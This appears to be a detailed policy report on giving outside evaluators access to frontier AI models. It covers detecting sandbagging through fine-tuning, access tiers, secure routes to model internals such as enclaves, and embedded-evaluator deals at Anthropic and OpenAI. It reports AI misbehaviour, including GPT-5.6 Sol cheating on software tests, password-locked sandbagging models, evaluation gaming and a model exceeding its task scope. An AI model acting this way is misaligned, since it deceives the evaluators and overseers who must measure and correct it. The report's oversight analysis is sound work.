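|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 88 | 16 | 18 points | 2.4 points |
| Older model | 56 | 32 | 6 points | 2.3 points |

The model under test improves by 12 points more than the older one. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 19 points, so the result meets the first ground for escalation. If the same proportions came from only 100 challenges, the interval would run from about −1 to 25 points, and the result would not qualify. The evaluator therefore needs both fine-tuning and enough sampling for 400 challenges. It should also repeat the training a few times, because this calculation leaves out random variation between training runs.

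The 10-point threshold also comes from the game, where a model counted as sandbagging only if a password raised its score on some test by at least 10 points. Here the threshold applies to the difference between two models. Passing it is good evidence of a hidden ability but not proof, because the newer model might just learn faster.

Escalation should give the evaluator only the extra access needed to resolve that doubt. The evaluator could ask the developer to run a probe on the developer's servers and return only the scores. It could also read raw chains of thought from failed challenges on the developer's screen, without downloading them. The developer reasonably refused both kinds of access at the start, because the training test measures whether the model can solve the challenges, and probes and chains of thought mainly help explain why it didn't. A named person at the developer should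 decide within two business days, and the end date should move if the extra work needs more time.

If the model under test improves no more than the older one, the evaluator reports finding no sign of a hidden ability with this method. That result alone does not justify a request for deeper access, or almost every study would end with one. But it offers only limited reassurance, because all the sandbagging models in the game were password-locked.

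On 27 November the credentials expire and the developer deletes the fine-tuned copies. The evaluator keeps its scores, stores the transcripts for another 90 days in case someone challenges the result, and then destroys them. If the evaluator discovers a dangerous ability during the evaluation, it tells the developer within 24 hours.

### Bundles or tailored permissions?

Under Charnock and colleagues' levels, this request would need AL2 because AL1 doesn't include fine-tuning. The study uses four of the nine kinds of model access in AL2: querying, the helpful-only version, control of the filters, and fine-tuning. AL2 would also provide the chains of thought and filter design that the developer refused to share. It doesn't list access to an older model, and without that the evaluator might mistake ordinary learning for a hidden ability. The follow-up probe could require AL3, which adds adversarial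 prompts and full transcripts of the developer's internal tests.

A tier bundles permissions for a typical study, so it will usually give a particular study some permissions it doesn't need and may leave out one that it does need. Charnock and colleagues avoid much of this problem by letting developers choose from a menu of permissions. But when developers and researchers choose item by item, they lose much of the speed and clarity that tiers were meant to provide.

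Tailoring each grant of access takes staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count among the main obstacles to wider access. If a developer receives 40 requests a year and each takes 60 hours to assess and set up, that is 2,400 hours, more than one full-time job. Negotiating the exact permissions can also reduce the time left for testing. If negotiations take 10 of the 20 business days before a release, the evaluator loses half its testing time.

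Tailoring permissions to each study gives the developer more control over the research. An evaluator who has to justify each permission must also reveal its method in advance, and the developer can refuse any permission that might lead to an embarrassing result. A published tier, which bundles permissions together, gives the evaluator something definite to request. It also suits exploratory work, where a team can't predict which permissions it will need.

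The right choice depends on the permission. Let u be the share of studies that need it, r the expected harm of giving it to a study that doesn't, and k the cost of a separate decision, including delay. Bundling is cheaper if

(1 − u) · r < u · k

Suppose half of all studies need token probabilities, an unnecessary grant does £100 of expected harm, and a separate decision costs £2,000. Bundling the permission, so that every study gets it, costs an average of £50 per study. Tailoring access, with a separate decision for each study that needs the permission, costs an average of £1,000. If instead the permission is access to a helpful-only model, which one study in five needs, and an unnecessary grant does £50,000 of expected harm, bundling costs £40,000 per study and tailoring costs £400. Nobody can estimate the expected harm this precisely, but it makes sense to bundle permissions that are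 common and fairly harmless and to decide separately on those that are rare and dangerous.

There is a case for a hybrid design that gives every approved evaluator a standard bundle, such as high-volume sampling from a fixed version, a few token probabilities and basic documentation. Helpful-only models, raw reasoning and supervised fine-tuning would be optional additions with ready-made safeguards, and the developer would have to accept or refuse requests for them by a deadline. The developer would consider requests for activations, gradients and training data case by case. For exploratory work, it could approve a short period of broad access on its own servers, after which the researchers would have to name the parts they still need.

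If 30 of the 40 yearly requests fit the standard terms and take 8 hours each, while the other 10 still take 60 hours each, the total falls from 2,400 hours to 840. The hybrid also fits other recommendations. Hurel and colleagues recommend shared levels with adjustments for sensitivity, timing and scale, and Bucknall and Trager combine tiers of trust with case-by-case decisions.

A hybrid of a standard bundle and individually approved additions can still go wrong if reviewers never consider the additions in combination, such as fine-tuning access to a helpful-only model. The standard bundle will also need revision as research changes. If nine out of ten evaluators request the same addition, the developer should consider including it in the bundle. The developer should also check the usage logs and remove standard permissions that almost nobody uses.

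## How can researchers study a model's internals without holding its weights?

Researchers can get full or partial de facto white-box access in several ways while the weights stay on machines the developer trusts. These methods differ mainly in how freely researchers can explore the model and whether the developer sees what they are testing.

### Sending back the probe instead of the activations

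Suppose the interpretability team wants to train a probe on one layer of a model. At that layer, the activations for each token are 8,192 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes. A million tokens then yield

1,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 16 GB

A simple probe multiplies each of the 8,192 numbers in a token's activations by a separate weight and adds up the results. The probe is therefore about the same size as one token's activations, which is 16 KB. If the developer trains the probe on its own servers and returns only the probe, it sends out a million times less data than if it returned the activations.

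Releasing probes instead of raw activations also makes the weights harder to steal. A dishonest researcher might find a way to hide pieces of the weights inside the results. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 800 GB, so copying it this way would take about 49 downloads of raw activations or about 49 million probes. At 1,000 probes a day, that would take more than 130 years.

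Even small results can reveal secrets about a model. A researcher who receives a probe with 8,192 weights knows that the layer is 8,192 numbers wide, and can also work out the width from a set of logits. A developer that wants to hide the width can return only the probe's accuracy score.

A researcher who receives only a probe's score can't explore the activations behind it. Suppose the probe tells true statements from false ones with 90% accuracy. It might have found the model's representation of truth, or it might have learned to detect length because the false statements happen to be longer. A researcher with the raw activations could plot them, see that they cluster by length and fix the dataset. With only the score, the researcher has to think of this explanation first and then ask for a test of it. The score also can't reveal something nobody was looking for, such as a third group of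 statements that the model treats as neither true nor false.

As a compromise, the developer could reduce each token's activations to two numbers, which is enough for a scatter plot. For a million tokens, that comes to 4 MB, about 1/4,000 the size of the raw data. Or it could release the full activations for 1,000 random tokens, which is 16 MB. Either would let the researcher look for unexpected patterns, although some might not appear in the two numbers or in the sample.

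### Research APIs

The most restrictive route is an API with a fixed list of approved operations. For the probe study, the team uploads its labelled statements and names a layer, and the server returns the score and deletes the activations. Other operations on the list could switch off a component or add a steering vector.

The developer writes all the code, so researchers can't run anything it hasn't checked. The weights and raw activations stay hidden, but researchers still learn whatever the operations return. They also need to know a little about the architecture to choose a layer, though the developer could let them specify "halfway through the model" instead of a layer number.

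This suits established methods, but a team with a new method has to persuade the developer to build another operation, and may wait months to learn that the idea doesn't work.

### NNsight and NDIF

A more flexible system lets researchers write their own operations. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a software library and a shared computing service that do this for open-weight models. An experiment goes through five steps:

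1. The researcher writes code that reads or changes parts of the model, and marks the values to return.
2. NNsight turns the code into an "intervention graph", which lists the operations and where each one connects to the model's own computation. Nothing has run yet.
3. NNsight sends the graph to a server that already has the model loaded.
4. The server runs the model and carries out the operations at the right points.
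5. The server sends back the marked values and nothing else.

In one example, the researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and uses three lines of code to set three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth".

Running an experiment remotely adds roughly the same delay whatever the model's size. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights, the remote service NDIF was faster than loading the model on a dedicated machine for models with 3 billion weights or more. NDIF also clearly outperformed Petals, an older system that sends activations to the researcher's computer and back whenever the researcher wants to change them.

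NDIF is free for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows that the models it hosts include Llama-3.1-405B. Few university groups could run a model that large themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed interpretability papers and found that 61% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%.

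Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. The forum post *vllm lens*, which presents a newer tool for the largest open models, cites research that found signs of gaming evaluations in a model with 750 billion weights and awareness of being evaluated in one with a trillion, but found neither in smaller models. The tool can spread a model across several machines, but unless it is adapted, it is less flexible than NNsight.

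Neither tool gives access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt their system and still keep the weights secret, which seems right, but they would have to modify it. NDIF users work with a copy of the weights, which prevents one user from altering the model for everyone else. It may not prevent users from extracting the weights, but that hardly matters when the weights are public. Users also download the model's structure without the weights, so they can see the architecture. A developer of a closed model would need to block requests for the weights, limit the size of results and perhaps disguise the structure.

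The intervention graph should make such checks easier, because it is a list of known operations that software can inspect before anything runs. Anthropic has a similar internal system, Garçon, which runs whatever code its users write. Such code is harder to check, and each user needs a separate copy of the model because sharing one would be unsafe.

### Code written on mock data

If an analysis is too unusual to be covered by a list of permitted operations, the developer can give the researcher a mock model, which accepts the same inputs as the real one and returns outputs in the same format, but with invented contents. The researcher writes and debugs the analysis on the mock. The developer's staff then read the code, run it on the real model and return the results.

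For the probe study, the mock could return random numbers in place of activations. A probe trained on them should be correct about half the time. Researchers can't learn anything about the real model from that result, but it confirms that the code works.

The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, software for submitting, approving and running such code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that OpenMined has deployed its infrastructure with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online.

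This route hides everything about the real model except its format and the approved results. It is slow because a person has to read each new version of the code. Real data can also break code that worked on the mock. For example, a few extremely large activations might ruin a probe's training, and the researcher would have to find the cause without seeing the activations.

### Hiding the test from the developer

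With all three of these routes, the developer can see what the researcher is doing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that this is a serious and neglected problem. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private, and R the information that it needs from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem if

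P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the model's owner each need information that the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need the model's activations. The owner may need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the obvious check is to read the evaluator's prompts.

Evaluators have good reasons to hide their prompts. Questions about weapons or hacking may contain dangerous information. A developer that has the questions or knows the scoring method can also raise the score, deliberately or by accident, without improving the model. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way, using software that recognised an official test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such clues, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

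The problem already affects ordinary testing. Evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 model only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, partly because the fully private questions would have had to pass through OpenAI's API. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep their data, but an evaluator may be unable to verify this.

There are also arguments for being open about tests, since other researchers can't easily criticise a secret test and a developer may know how to improve it. METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic said afterwards that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that accreditation could provide assurance of evaluators' quality, and that developers can help by telling evaluators more about the model.

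Whether a study needs this secrecy depends on its research question. A truth probe trained on public statements involves little that needs hiding, so a research API would be enough. Secrecy matters much more for a private test of whether a model can help build a weapon.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is hardware that isolates a computation even from the company that owns the machine. It can also prove which software it is running, which is called attestation. This lets two organisations combine their secrets without showing them to each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

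1. A chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. The cloud company can't read that memory.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave and signs it.
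4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to use.
5. If it matches, the developer sends the weights through an encrypted connection, and the evaluator sends the questions.
6. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs it, sends the results to whoever should receive them and shuts down.

The fingerprint is reassuring only if both sides know what the software does. But the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for analysing the replies may be trade secrets, so PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code. A companion tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

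OpenMined has tested enclaves with two groups of partners. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute that used public material in place of real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a pilot with a closed Google model and private prompts. The evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. AVERI used prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium.

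| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a public model with at most 1.5 billion weights | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model of undisclosed size |
| Task | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Private prompts on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 on Microsoft's cloud | One NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud |
| Time or overhead | 28 minutes for the whole process, including 71 seconds to transfer the material and run the test | Not measured; Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of under 5% |
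| Outcome | The process worked, but the model's architecture was visible | Evaluators didn't see the weights, and Google didn't see the prompts or replies |

In the 2024 pilot, participants spent almost all the time agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. Trask and colleagues likewise report that legal agreements and code review now delay this kind of evaluation more than computing does.

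The 2026 pilot was the more important test because both sides had real secrets to protect. The earlier test had not involved any, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. But the technical report gives no scores, so it is evidence that the procedure works, not that the procedure changes what evaluators find.

Evaluators also still had to trust Google quite a lot. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and was the party the prompts were hidden from. Google's own service checked the attestation. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. A neutral cloud company would remove part of this problem.

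Neither pilot gave evaluators access to activations or gradients. In principle, an enclave could train a probe and release only the result. OpenMined's team has suggested adding NNsight to help hide a model's architecture. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this on a closed model. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both models and data, and plans to use the results for voluntary standards.

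### Can enclaves run the largest models?

Encryption slows a model down, but estimates of how much vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that H100 chips lost 4–8% of their throughput, and less with larger workloads. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on the same type of Google machine as the Gemini pilot used. A model with 7 billion weights lost about 15% of its normal throughput, and one with 30 billion lost about 17%. The paper's headline figures of 17.7% and 21.1% are higher because they divide the same losses by the slower speed under encryption.

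The best results at a larger scale come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which tested newer B200 chips with models of up to 397 billion weights. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four chips and about 3% on eight. Standard software not tuned for the enclave could lose 30–40%. The overhead for training on eight chips was 10–13%, which is relevant to studies that involve fine-tuning. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures, but their paired tests on the same machine are a sound way to measure the overhead.

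The low overhead figures may not apply to interpretability. Encryption adds a delay of at least 12 microseconds each time the main processor sends a command to the GPU. Software can avoid most of this by bundling a whole step of the model's computation into one command. In a synthetic test, bundling reduced the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times. Interpretability code often pauses between layers to read or change values, which could make bundling difficult. Copying data is less of a problem, since 16 GB of activations would leave the GPU in under two seconds at the measured speed of about 10 GB a second.

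Even a doubling of the running time would be tolerable for a single study that took weeks to negotiate. Model size is a bigger obstacle. Eight B200 chips together have about 1.5 TB of usable memory. A model with a trillion weights fits at one byte per weight but not at two, and it needs further memory to run. Models too large for one machine have to be spread over several. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure encrypted traffic between machines, but expect it to be harder to make efficient. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of many machines as the next milestone.

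There is good published evidence that enclaves can run large models on a single eight-chip machine at a reasonable speed. There is less evidence that they are secure. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection works and measured only its effect on performance. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for example by inferring protected data from a chip's timing or power use. Trask and colleagues warn that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model.

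### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In an audit, the developer could first publish a commitment, a kind of digital seal that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The evaluator would then send its test questions, and the developer would run the model and return the answers with a proof that they came from the sealed weights. The evaluator could check the proof with ordinary software.

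For the probe study, the developer could prove that an accuracy score came from the sealed model and the agreed statements, so it couldn't invent the score or quietly use a better-behaved model. The proof wouldn't show that customers receive the same model unless the developer also tied the public version to the same seal.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights well, but the two audit proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examined both assume the developer can see the entire audit, including the test. Producing a proof also takes far more computation than running the model, so the method is better suited to checking a few important claims than to an exploratory study of a million tokens.

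### Supervised work on site

Researchers can also visit the developer and work on its computers. They might look at raw activations on a machine without an internet connection, run experiments while an employee is present, and leave with notes that the developer has reviewed. This lets them take away what they learned without taking the weights, because 16 GB of numbers is too much to memorise.

Working in a secure room under the developer's supervision lets researchers explore more freely than they can through a research API. If a plot looks strange, they can make another one at once or ask the engineer who built the model. But they will learn facts about the architecture, and the developer can watch them work. Each study also requires travel, supervision and a secure room.

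On-site evaluation now looks feasible for small projects. METR's three investigators worked at OpenAI in 2026, though they mostly read transcripts and didn't study activations. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell had called on-site evaluation the preferred format but unfeasible at the time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* argues that routine scrutiny needs technical infrastructure that can scale, which is a more lasting concern.

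### Which routes protect both sides?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* sets four goals for secure access, and no existing method meets all four. Access should be easy for the developer to set up, reveal nothing about the model to the auditor, reveal nothing about the audit to the developer, and not weaken the developer's cybersecurity.

| Route | What the researcher can't see | What the developer can't see | Freedom to explore |
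|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Weights, raw activations and most of the architecture | Nothing | Low |
| Remote experiments | Weights, if the developer adds restrictions | Nothing | High |
| Code written on mock data | Weights and all unapproved results | Nothing | Low |
| Enclave | Weights, and parts of the code | Prompts, replies, and parts of the code | Low |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights | Nothing | Low |
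| Work on site | Weights, if the computers block access to them | Little | High |

Of these routes, only enclaves use technical means to protect both the model and the test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest another possibility, a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. An intermediary requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on someone to trust.

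Enclaves protect secrets partly by requiring both sides to approve the code in advance, which is awkward for a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for. Remote experiments on the developer's servers, with a clean team reading the logs, are probably better for exploratory interpretability. Enclaves are better suited to a finished test that would lose its value if the developer saw it.

### Limits on the developer's own researchers

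Employees can steal weights too, and most of them don't need a copy to do their work. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends that developers give fewer people direct access to the weights and harden the interfaces that everyone else uses. An interface that lets employees run experiments without copying the model can let outside researchers do the same.

When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that access to the weights required authorisation from two people. It also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Such a limit hinders theft much more than research. At 1 GB a day, copying an 800 GB model would take more than two years, but researchers could still export about 60,000 probes every day.

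A developer that has built these systems for its own staff has less reason to call deep access for outsiders impractical. It would still need to make a narrower version for outsiders, with checks on the code and on the size of the results, because a system like Garçon runs any code its users write, which is safe only if those users are trustworthy. If a developer's own interpretability team can do a study without direct access to the weights, an outside team proposing the same study probably can too.

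## What access do outside evaluators get in practice?

Most outside researchers reach closed models through the same APIs as paying customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give researchers API credits. Credits pay for more sampling but add no permissions, so they don't help a team that needs activations or raw chains of thought.

A few organisations get more access to assess a model, usually for a short time before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, or to add evidence about them.

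### Tests before a release

In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Even AL1, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels, allows at least 20 business days. An evaluator who sees something strange on the fourth day of a one-week test has little time to find out whether the model or the test caused it.

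For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR (2026) lists the following access:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards
- raw chains of thought
- a guide to running the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR still couldn't get a usable measurement of the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment or extracting hidden solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test are meant to take 16 hours or more, and deeper access to the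 model would not have added longer ones. Information from the company was more useful, and METR praised OpenAI for catching the cheating with its own monitoring and sharing what it found.

Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier checkpoints, according to its *Scheming research*. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

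AISI had a different problem with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fixed a problem with the safeguards and said its external red-teaming showed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI couldn't properly test that version, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for it. An evaluator with every permission it needs may still be unable to vouch for the released product if the developer changes the safeguards after testing. A quick retest would probably have needed no new permissions, only the final version and a few more days.

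For other risks, testing the final version comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A dangerous model could cause harm while a company is using it internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this argument, but the break-in fits it well.

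### Models that most researchers can't use

Until 2026, researchers without special access could usually at least query the newest models. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. METR tested it and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but researchers outside the limited release couldn't query it at all. In the summer, according to The Decoder, the US government was blocking Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI later decided not to release its next Astra model because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

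If a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, developers have a good safety reason for such restrictions, but that reason justifies refusing a version without safeguards more than it justifies refusing all access. A team studying bias in hiring might need 5,000 replies about job applicants and none about hacking. The developer could run the team's prompts itself and return the replies, or provide an account that accepts only prompts about job applicants. Otherwise the team has to study an older model, which may not behave like the newest one.

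Restricted releases also make the public more dependent on the few evaluators who do get access, and on what their contracts let them publish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside a developer's organisation for a period. Companies had tried embedding evaluators on a small scale before publicly committing to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on an embedded red-teaming exercise and on models and information that the participating developers shared.

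From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The two researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

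In September, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, calling it "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Reuters reports that Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

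Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, but the details of its access and reporting were still unsettled. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

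This is a reasonable concern even if everyone at Faculty is honest. If Accenture earns far more from selling Anthropic's products than from evaluating them, a damaging report could cost it more than the evaluation brings in. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, agreed that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Those evaluators would still depend on Anthropic's goodwill, since it would decide who gets access.

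In October, METR proposed a more exact standard for evaluating unreleased models. Mother Jones, an American magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes from the proposal. Evaluators who run independent experiments would ideally get about the same code and infrastructure as an employee "studying similar questions". This would include the company's simulation tools and the code it uses for training. Under METR's proposed approach to incidents, investigators would also read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

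### Who controls the findings?

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported editorial independence for evaluators, but two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators who had worked with it before have control over their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

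Both companies worry that people working on site could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A ban on individuals would still let an organisation send different people to each company, but a ban on whole organisations would have prevented METR from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn. Few evaluators have experience comparable to METR's.

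Redaction is hardest to settle when a fact is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Suppose a training method taught a model to hide its mistakes. Details of the method might help a competitor, but without them other researchers can't judge whether the method caused the behaviour. A redacted report could still say that training caused it and that the evidence is confidential. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, which is better than trusting the developer alone but worse than seeing the evidence.

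An evaluator can also soften a report without any redaction. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions. OpenAI wrote its own report, which METR and Redwood didn't see before publication.

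Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. A public letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, asks for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Contract terms can protect a single report, but it is harder to protect evaluators from being left out of future evaluations.

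### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's October agreement with METR came much closer to the September pledges. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

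Anthropic gave up the right to block METR from publishing its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

These terms are part of a system with three levels:

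| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Narrow reviews, for example by the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | Doesn't need Anthropic's approval |
| Highest, so far only METR | Close to an employee's | METR decides, apart from removals in narrow categories |

Here, evaluators with more access also have more freedom to publish. This makes sense if both depend on trust, but it makes results from the lower access level hard to interpret. If ten evaluators carry out narrow reviews and Anthropic withholds permission to publish the three unfavourable ones, the public sees only the seven favourable reports. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this. A list of every completed review, including unpublished ones, would let readers check whether any are missing.

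Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, thinks the agreement raises questions about independent oversight and transparency. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* were divided. John Strand, who owns a security company, thought the agreement was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed it but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

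Krell is probably right about the volume. Even for one incident, the three Hugging Face investigators had to leave most of their reading to AI agents. Six people with access to every risk review, incident report and training record would have to ignore most of them. But it matters that they, rather than the company, would choose what to ignore.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's relations with outside evaluators became more strained in October, when it dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to the newsletter thezvi, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The newsletter takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but warns that they could discourage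 other employees from talking openly to evaluators. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees who are unsure of the rules may say nothing.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (an interpretability company) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI presented the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

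Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of each organization's pilot. The table combines these accounts with OpenAI's descriptions and press reports.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert their developers' control, and would anyone notice? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and what did existing checks miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? |
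| Permissions | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant training data and test results; records of training interventions; monitoring systems and what they flagged; some staff | Analysis of internals on Goodfire's platform; "deep access" to internal models and systems | Sampling from checkpoints; transcripts from training and tests; monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents; some staff |
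| Time | Four months, with six people | A short pilot | A short pilot | Six weeks from early December |
| Limits | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can talk to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | One training run; a narrower scope than METR proposed | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access |
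| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models |

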